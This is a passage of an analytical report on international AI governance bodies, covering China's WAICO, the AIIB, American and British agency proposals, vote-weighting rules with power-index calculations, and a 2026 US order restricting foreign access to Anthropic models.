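A dispute with Japan suggests that China might be reassured if its own experts could check an international agency's findings. In 2023 the IAEA found that Japan's plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant met international safety standards. China rejected the finding and banned Japanese seafood. A year later Japan agreed to let Chinese and other foreign experts take their own samples under the agency's supervision. The samples showed nothing abnormal, and in June 2025 China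 lifted part of the ban. Sampling could settle the scientific question, but it didn't prevent China from stopping the imports again that November during a quarrel over Taiwan.

### From a proposal to a ratification

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an AI cooperation organization in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific leaders that November. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees a wider change in Chinese diplomacy, from concentrating on infrastructure and technical standards to trying to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links this ambition to how recent Chinese models have been catching up with American ones in quality.

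Ministers and officials from 29 countries signed the agreement on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The countries included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Serbia, which is a candidate for EU membership. No Western country signed, and India's World expects none to join. The Beijing news site Qianlong reported that Dominica, Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on July 30 and 31. By mid-August, 38 countries had signed.

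Signing the agreement does not by itself bind a state to it, and the agreement enters into force only after three states ratify it. The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification on November 6 in a single sentence, without any reservation. Three days later, according to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first to ratify and referred to 38 founding members. The organization still needed two more ratifications before it could legally begin.

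WAICO is outside the UN system (*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, China Economic Review, 2026), which is awkward for a government that insists on the UN as the main forum. China responds that the organization follows the UN Charter and is tasked with promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI. Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. But that initiative supported talks within the UN, where China would have had to negotiate the text with the United States and Europe, whereas in Shanghai it could invite governments to sign a finished text.

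### What the agreement allows

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating members' rules and technical standards. It has two organs, a Secretariat and a Council in which every member has a seat. Any state can apply to join, and the Council decides on applications.

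The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum. It tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 votes could carry a decision. Magliveras incorrectly gives the number as 13. The table gives the thresholds for three membership sizes, assuming no abstentions.

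| | 3 members | 29 members | 38 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum | 2 | 20 | 26 |
| Votes to pass a decision at bare quorum | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| Votes to pass a decision if all members vote | 2 | 20 | 26 |
| Votes to block a decision if all members vote | 2 | 10 | 13 |

Abstentions could greatly lower these numbers. Many organizations do not count abstaining members as voting, and the OPCW did not count them when it dismissed Bustani. Under that reading, if 26 of 38 members attended a meeting and 20 of them abstained, four of the remaining six votes would be enough. Magliveras also warns that a single vote could carry a decision in an organization of three members, though this could happen only if the other members present abstained.

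These rules give China very little formal power, far less than the United States has at the IMF. China is one of 38 members, with 2.6% of the votes and no veto. If all members vote, it needs 25 allies to pass a decision and 12 to block one. In a Council of three, the other two members could outvote it.

Seeking consensus gives each member some power to delay decisions. The chairperson, whom the Council elects with regard to a fair geographical spread, presumably decides when every effort to reach consensus has failed. The agreement gives no detail about the chairperson's powers, so these will depend on the Council's rules of procedure.

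The first states to ratify can therefore adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues before the others arrive, an advantage that does not appear in the voting rules. In theory, China and two governments dependent on it could do this alone. A low threshold also serves the innocent purpose of letting an organization start work quickly. China used the same threshold for the International Organization for Mediation, which it founded in Hong Kong in 2025 to help settle disputes between states. That body's first head was Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong. If a Chinese official also became the first head of WAICO's Secretariat, China would influence both the organization's first rules and what reaches the Council.

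### Money and the seat in Shanghai

WAICO will base its dues on each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Countries in the top class have traditionally paid 50 units, while those in the lowest have paid half a unit. WAICO's Council can also take account of a country's level of development and ability to pay.

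This scale could keep China's share of the dues fairly modest. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members paid an average of three, China would provide 31% of the total. If the others averaged ten, its share would be 12%. Members that could afford the higher classes would gain some protection against dependence on the host by paying at those rates.

Dues may be the smaller part of the organization's income, however. The agreement also allows contributions from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, as well as revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organization's purposes or functions. This safeguard is useful, but a Council whose members wanted free computing power from a Chinese company would have little reason to apply it strictly.

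China can also fund work alongside the organization directly, rather than through its budget. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If Chinese ministries pay for these places directly, they can choose the trainees and the syllabus without asking the Council, much as donors choose which of the IAEA's needs to fund.

A member can leave WAICO on a year's notice. Threatening to leave would give most members only modest leverage, because the organization could manage without their money. But if China left, WAICO would lose its host and probably its largest source of funds and technology, so Beijing would seldom need to make the threat openly to have influence.

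Having the headquarters in Shanghai also gives China control over visas and the local networks. Taiwan is likely to be the first difficulty. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China regards it as a province and would not let it join an organization of states. China has kept Taiwan out of technical bodies based elsewhere. The Montreal-based International Civil Aviation Organization, then led by a Chinese secretary-general, did not invite Taiwan to its 2016 assembly, though it had invited Taiwan in 2013. In Shanghai, China could also keep individual Taiwanese engineers out of meetings by refusing them entry, without a Council vote.

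### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China also founded and hosts the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), and is its largest shareholder. Xi proposed the bank in 2013. It opened in Beijing in January 2016 and now has about 110 members. The Obama administration urged its allies not to join. The United States and Japan stayed out, but Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korea joined.

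China has about 26.5% of the votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The most important decisions need the support of two-thirds of the governors, holding at least three-quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone. Its share is about 1.5 percentage points more than it needs for this veto, almost the same margin as the United States has at the IMF. China's veto also covers the choice of president, whereas the United States can't veto the choice of the IMF's managing director, which needs only a simple majority. Both of the AIIB's presidents, Jin Liqun and, since January 2026, Zou Jiayi, were previously Chinese vice-ministers of finance.

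In 2015, Chinese officials said that they were not seeking a veto at the AIIB and that China's share of the votes would fall as more countries joined. That share has stayed above 25%, which gives China a veto, even though China objects to the American veto at the IMF. China's share of the votes is, however, smaller than its share of the bank's capital.

The most serious charge against the bank came from Bob Pickard, the Canadian who ran its communications. He resigned in June 2023 and left China at once, saying he feared for his safety. He alleged that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank and that its culture was toxic. The bank called his claims baseless. Canada suspended its dealings with the bank and began a review, which it extended that December.

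In July 2023 the bank published an internal review that found no evidence of improper influence on its decisions. The review was limited evidence, because the bank was investigating itself and took less than a month. Pickard's evidence was also limited. The Party has around 100 million members, including much of China's professional class, so the bank could hardly recruit experienced Chinese officials without hiring some Party members. Pickard's job let him observe the president's office, but he probably saw much less of how the bank chose its loans.

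Party membership creates a conflict of loyalties, because the bank's founding treaty says its staff owe their duty entirely to the bank, while the Party requires members to carry out its decisions. An outside investigation could have checked whether Party bodies met inside the bank and whether they discussed its business.

The bank's lending gives some evidence that it is independent of China. India, China's rival, has been the bank's largest borrower. On June 17, 2020, two days after Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other in a border clash, the bank approved a $750 million loan to India. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended its activities in Russia and Belarus, although China opposed Western sanctions. The bank may have done so to protect its credit rating, since it borrows in dollars. Both decisions also helped China show that the bank was respectable, which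 fits Stone's account of how a leading state follows the rules in ordinary times. A loan to a country with which China had cut off normal relations would be stronger evidence of independence.

Many of the AIIB's rules and habits came from the World Bank, and its European shareholders expected it to keep them. WAICO has no Western members to expect the same of it. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large enough to disagree with China, but they have fewer AI specialists, which would make it harder for them to check the Secretariat's technical work.

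### What equal votes leave out

Chinese officials reportedly sought a better rating in the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by ease of doing business. In 2017 a draft of the new ranking put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. The Bank's leaders were then seeking support for a capital increase. Staff changed some of the data, and the published ranking put China 78th. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, concluded in 2021 that senior managers had pressed for the change, including Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017. She denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's board kept her on as managing director.

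China had less than 5% of the Bank's votes. The investigators did not show that any Chinese official had ordered the change. Perhaps none had to, since the managers knew what China wanted and were also seeking things from it. The same could easily happen in Shanghai, where the Secretariat will depend on China for much more than the Bank did.

China can also influence the other members' votes. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues found that African countries that voted with China at the UN got more Chinese aid. Several of WAICO's signatories, including Laos and Pakistan, owe China large debts. China could use aid and debt relief to win a two-thirds majority, as the United States appears to have used aid and loans to gain votes at the Security Council.

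American critics concentrate on trade and technology. Cronin, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, calls WAICO, combined with Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure, a "tech trap" worse than the debt trap he thinks China's Belt and Road lending created. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect the spread of Chinese standards to lower barriers for Chinese exporters and raise costs for American ones. Their fear is plausible, but it is partly about competition. Standards that suit Chinese companies amount to capture only if WAICO adopts them against its own purposes, which include a "non-discriminatory" environment for developing AI.

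The trap may also be easier to escape than Cronin suggests, because users who have downloaded a Chinese model could keep running their copies if relations with China worsened. Dependence would build up more slowly, as engineers learned to use Chinese systems and came to rely on Chinese support. According to ChinaTechNews, Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded more than three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Downloads are a poor count of users, because one company's automated systems can fetch the same model thousands of times. Alicia García Herrero, an economist interviewed by CEIAS, doubts that Chinese companies can afford to keep releasing models that others can copy, because nobody can charge much for them.

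WAICO's defenders emphasize representation. Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, argues in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that unilateral governance is giving way to something more representative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thinks the organization could become a leading international institution for AI. They have a point, since Kenya has as many votes in WAICO as China but had no vote on Washington's chip rules. Joining also leaves governments free to pursue other options, and some may use membership to get better offers from the United States.

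Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks on the evidence so far that WAICO mostly brings together work that China already does with individual developing countries. It might bring China new partners, a reliable group of supporters at the UN and more customers for Chinese AI, but do little to write global rules. She adds that sudden changes in American policy, such as restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, make China look like the more predictable supplier.

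The organization has not yet made any decisions that outsiders could check for favouritism. The first may come from its service for matching suppliers with buyers. If the service recommended Chinese models and cloud services but found reasons to leave out comparable American, French or Indian ones, the organization would be going against its own purposes to favour its host. Safety testing would be more revealing. Blablová mentions studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western ones. The Secretariat could run such tests itself and publish the results, but it would be criticising Chinese companies while relying on China for its visas, its premises and probably much of its money.

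## Proposed AI agencies and who could steer them

Several American and British proposals go much further than WAICO. They would create a body to test advanced models, decide who may buy the best chips, halt the most ambitious AI research or build the most powerful systems itself. Most assume that no such body would work without the United States, but they differ in how much control they would give it.

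### OpenAI's US-led forum

On May 13, 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. He compared it to the IAEA, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested building the body by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

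The comparison with the IAEA is loose, because the United States has only one vote on that agency's Board and is not allowed to instruct its staff. If CAISI were the hub of the new body, American civil servants would do much of the technical work, and they have to follow their government's instructions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a fuller proposal in the Financial Times on July 1. His "US-led international forum" would include governments and independent experts. It would set standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman thought the forum could also restrain AI companies tempted to race unsafely.

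Under this plan, whoever judges that a country has broken the rules can cut off its access to AI. The forum's approval might not be enough to get access, because American export controls would still apply to American models, and a country that followed every rule could still have to wait for a licence from the US government. The plan would therefore need to settle whether a country that obeyed the rules but quarrelled with the United States would keep its access.

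Two weeks later, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) argued that the United States should settle its own national standard first and then build the global framework on it. Lehane wanted CAISI at the centre of testing, and described a framework for "democratic AI" without mentioning China. Other countries would then join a system whose main rules Congress and American companies had already written. Governments that thought those rules unfair would have little chance to change them.

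In the reporting, neither man specified voting rules, a budget or a headquarters for the body, and Altman left enforcement open. According to SiliconANGLE, analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the G7 should accept the industry's offer only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

### A treaty run by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that would give the two leading AI powers joint control. They think AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, so the treaty would stop anyone from building it until it could be made safe, which might take decades.

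The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access.

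Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. If each had one vote, each would in effect have a veto. They could later admit other countries with significant power over AI. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the Council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes.

Neither country could easily capture this arrangement alone. The draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, so neither government would have to rely on inspectors it suspected of bias. The greater danger is that the two would agree to enforce the rules leniently against each other. Other countries could do little to object, though they too would face inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt forbidden projects.

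Developing countries could fairly compare the Council to the five nuclear powers of the NPT, but the ban on large training runs would also bind the United States and China, which is what India asked of the great powers in 1960. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, could leak secrets through inspections and carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse.

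Either the United States or China could wreck the treaty by leaving. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so if China left, the United States could not keep to the limits for long. Either government could demand concessions by threatening to leave, but only if it could persuade the other that it preferred a race to the existing terms.

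### A shared project with an American majority

Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, has published a tentative plan for several governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites.

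The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China could join later, since the United States would presumably not accept it as a founder. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless the project approved. The project would therefore license its own competitors, which would give it a reason to refuse them regardless of what the United States wanted.

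Votes would depend on financial contributions. The United States would fund and own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together fund and own 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%, but companies could not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, including the choice of the project's head if that counted as an ordinary decision. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed. The other members would have at most 48% of the votes, so they could not pass anything without the United States.

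The United States could also meet the two-thirds voting requirement alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, it would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. The only check on it would then be the founders' separate vote, where it would need the support of five of the eight other founders.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards, because half the data centres would be in the United States and an American government might seize them. Every founder would have a switch to shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

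These safeguards could restrain the host more than votes could, but they have weaknesses. The project would have to decrypt the weights to run the model, at least inside the chips, and half of those chips would be on American soil. A switch in nine capitals would also let each founder halt the project over an unrelated dispute. The United States might well refuse to let eight foreign governments turn off its largest data centres.

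The other founders would have bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and Germany provide other essential parts of the chip supply chain. Forethought suggests that these countries form a coalition before approaching the United States, and that they could threaten to withhold supplies. Their position would weaken if the United States no longer needed those supplies, perhaps because the AI they had funded helped it develop replacements.

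### Belfield's agency, chip agreement and partnership

Some of these conflicts arise because one body would both build AI and license others to build it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes dividing the work among several institutions. Each country would regulate its own companies. An International AI Agency would harmonize national rules and check that countries enforced them. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a separate partnership with companies.

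Belfield would start the agency with joint tests by national AI safety institutes, then add common safeguards, monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. He expects access to chips to persuade governments to join.

The agency's certificate could be more valuable than a clean report from the IAEA. Belfield points out that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country without a certificate would therefore have few other places to buy chips. This power would make the agency worth capturing. The United States already refuses chips to China in its own name, but if it controlled the certificates, it could deny chips to a rival in the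 name of all the members.

The agency would also have to judge the American-led partnership that trained the largest models. The United States still imports most of its best AI chips from Taiwan and would need a certificate to do so, like any other country, so in theory the agency could punish violations by withholding it. But Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence and could hardly refuse to sell, and American companies design most of the chips. The penalty would therefore work much better against Brazil or India than against the United States.

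Belfield argues that a joint project of allies would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single government or a large technology company. The last step in his plan is to seek agreements with adversaries. By then China's rivals would already have written the rules and built the models, so China might see the agency much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

### A council with votes weighted by compute

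An agency could also give each member votes in proportion to its compute. This would attract the leading states, and it would have some justification, since the agency would have the most to inspect there. On Epoch AI's estimates, the United States would have 72% of the votes and China about 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that nine other members have 2% each, though the real division would be less even.

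Under a simple majority rule, the United States would control this council completely, because the other ten members together would have 28% of the votes. Designers might try to limit American control with one of three other rules.

The first is a threshold of 85%, which the IMF uses for its most important decisions. The United States would need 13 more percentage points to pass a measure. It could get them from China and two small members, or from seven small members.

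Another option is to cap any member's votes at 25. The effect depends on what happens to the 47 votes the United States would lose. If the agency cancels them, only 53 votes remain, and the American 25 are still 47% of the total. The United States could then pass a measure with the support of any one other member. Intelsat's permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, had a better rule. It capped each member of the governing board at 40% and shared the surplus equally among the others. Under that rule, with a cap of 25, each of the other ten members of the AI council would gain 4.7 votes, which would give China 14.7 and each small member 6.7.

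The last is a double majority, which requires more than half of the votes and more than half of the members, in this case six of eleven. The United States would need the support of five other members, and China's support would count no more than any other member's.

The Banzhaf index, which Leech applied to the IMF, offers a way to compare these rules. With 11 members, there are 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes. In each combination that passes a measure, a member voting yes is decisive if switching to no would make the measure fail. A member's index is its share of all these decisive votes.

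For example, at the 85% threshold, the United States, China and two small members together have 86% of the votes. All four are decisive, because the measure fails if any of them switches. With a third small member, the total is 88%. The measure then still passes if any one small member switches, so only the United States and China are decisive. Across all combinations, the United States is decisive 548 times, China 456 times and each small member 36 times. The total for all members is 1,328, so the American index is 548/1,328, or 41%.

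| Rule | Support the US needs to pass a measure | Support the US needs to block one | US index | China's index | Nine small members' index, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% threshold | China and 2 small members, or 7 small members | None | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| Cap of 25 votes, surplus cancelled | Any 1 member | Any 1 member | 98% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
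| Cap of 25 votes, surplus shared | China and 2 small members, or 4 small members | The same | 35% | 11% | 54% |
| Double majority | Any 5 members | None | 34% | 7% | 60% |

The American index is almost the same under the double majority as under the cap with a shared surplus, though the United States has a veto under only one of these rules. The index doesn't reflect this difference because it combines the power to pass with the power to block. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring them separately. He measured blocking power as the share of winning combinations that a member could defeat by switching to no, and the power to pass as the share of losing combinations that a member could turn into winning ones by switching to yes.

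On these measures, the United States could block 100% of winning combinations under both the 85% threshold and the double majority. It could turn only 37% of losing combinations into winning ones under the first rule and 45% under the second. With the cap and shared surplus, both figures are 73%. The high threshold and the double majority therefore make it harder for the United States to direct the agency against others, but still let it stop an inspection of its own data centres if inspections need the council's approval. Only the cap with a shared surplus removes that veto, and it would probably be the hardest rule for Washington to accept.

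These calculations treat every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic because several of the small members would probably be American allies. If all nine voted with the United States, the group would have 90% of the votes and could pass anything over China's objection, even at the 85% threshold.

The results also depend on how the agency measures compute. Epoch AI's older estimate, which covered large clusters of chips in May 2025, put about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. On those figures, the two countries would together hold about 90% of the votes and could pass anything at the 85% threshold without a third member. Governments would therefore have a reason to dispute the count. They could also gain votes by building more data centres, so the agency would be rewarding them for adding compute even though its purpose is safety.

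### When the home government cuts off access

An agency might be unable to do its technical work whatever its voting rules. A nuclear inspector can take away a sample of dust, but someone testing an unreleased AI model usually needs the company that owns it to provide access. A handful of companies own the most capable models. Most of these companies are American, and the US government can forbid them to give an agency access.

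On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

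The US government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow method. The company said other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

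The order's legal basis was uncertain. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests the department did not yet have it. The government never published the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

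According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, the department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the whole order on June 30. During the 18 days the order was in force, the European Union lost access to Mythos, which Anthropic had offered it only days before, after weeks of negotiation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the restrictions on foreign access also covered other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

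The order shows how easily the home government could stop an agency's tests, although it is not an example of capture, because it was not aimed at evaluators and the security concern may have been genuine. If the agency were about to publish a damaging finding about an American model, Washington could cite a security risk, cut off access and keep its evidence secret, so the agency could not tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

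Companies can also withhold access without being ordered to. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Britain's institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, though comparable American bodies had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes British officials' fear that American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason, and there is no report that the government asked it to withhold the model. OpenAI had let the same institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before, so this may have been a single company's decision.

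But an agency made by linking national institutes, as Lehane proposed, would depend on this kind of voluntary access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by TNW, expects more refusals. He says Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Many leading Chinese models have published weights, so anyone can test them without the Chinese government's permission. As long as that continues, an agency could report many more faults in Chinese models than in American ones only because it had better access to them. This could mislead readers into thinking that Chinese models are less safe, and China into thinking that the United States controls the agency.

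A research paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guaranteed access with each other instead of relying on contracts with companies. An AI agency could seek the same guarantee in its founding treaty. The guarantee would need to cover models before their release, when evaluators can still influence what a company does. It would also have to override export controls, and the United States would be reluctant to allow that.

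### Whether privilege is the price of joining

An agency would need American compute and models, so the United States may join only if it gets extra votes or a veto. Forethought uses this argument for the 52% share, reasoning that the United States would probably dominate AI anyway without an international project.

Supporters of weighted voting can point to the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, tentatively concludes that the Authority lost the United States as a member because it would not adopt weighted voting.

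The history gives the argument less support. President Reagan rejected the UN's treaty on the law of the sea in 1982, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. In 1994 other governments rewrote those rules to meet most American objections. They dropped a requirement that mining companies transfer technology to developing countries, and they reserved a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the country that then had the world's largest economy, the United States.

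Members of the Council have equal votes, but powerful states have another form of protection. The Council has chambers for different interests, such as large consumers of minerals, investors in mining and developing countries. A substantive decision normally needs two-thirds of the votes, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. The consumers' chamber, which includes the seat reserved for the United States, has only four members, so three of them could block a decision that the other 33 Council members supported.

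President Clinton signed the revised agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on joining. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, without the Authority's approval. The other governments had therefore conceded much of what the United States wanted, and it still did not become a member. Full weighted voting might have persuaded it to join, but the treaty's opponents in the Senate also objected to the treaty's effect on American sovereignty, which extra votes would not have changed.

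An AI agency could avoid part of this loss by making each privilege depend on membership. The other governments lose little from the reserved Council seat while the United States stays out. But developing countries permanently gave up the promise of mining technology, whether or not the United States joined.

Intelsat supports the argument better. The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the 1960s but wanted the legitimacy of an international one. At first, important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, low enough that the United States needed no European support, according to Forethought. Other countries joined on these terms and got a working satellite system. They then negotiated the permanent treaty, which capped any one member's votes.

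Forethought's AGI project would follow Intelsat's pattern. Its first treaty would be temporary, and members would agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This might not work as well as it did for satellites. The other Intelsat members became more important to the system as their own traffic grew, but the United States would have less reason to give up votes five years later if AGI had made it much stronger and less dependent on foreign suppliers.

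The argument also leaves out the differences between privileges. A veto over measures against itself would protect the United States from a hostile majority. A majority of the votes would also let it send inspectors to its rivals while blocking inspections of its own companies. The Seabed Authority offered the veto, and Forethought's plan gives the United States both privileges for ordinary decisions. A government that only feared unfair treatment could settle for the veto, so the other members would have reason to suspect that one insisting on a majority wanted more than protection.

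### Where the governments stand

The current American government is not asking for either. On November 19, 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed regulation that would control or stifle AI and "won't allow that to happen."

IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump opposed "robust regulation", while Anadolu's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, uses a word meaning "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "globalist", the remark leaves room for strict rules at home, such as June's order to Anthropic. Either version is a setback for supporters of an international inspectorate.

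Xi took a different line at the same summit, calling for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). He also urged the region's governments to use AI more widely and to cooperate on data, and offered $20 million for regional projects, but none of this commits China to accept inspectors.

The two governments have been more willing to talk to each other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at the Beijing summit in May to hold a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two sides established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S.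 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On November 11, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the AI dialogue with China had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Little is publicly known about what the two sides have discussed.

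A dialogue and an incident channel have no staff, budget or votes to capture. They suit an American government that, according to Chatham House, prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive decision-making. They also exclude every other country. If the two governments later agreed on limits, they could administer them through a two-member council, much as Scher and colleagues propose, and other countries would learn the terms afterwards.
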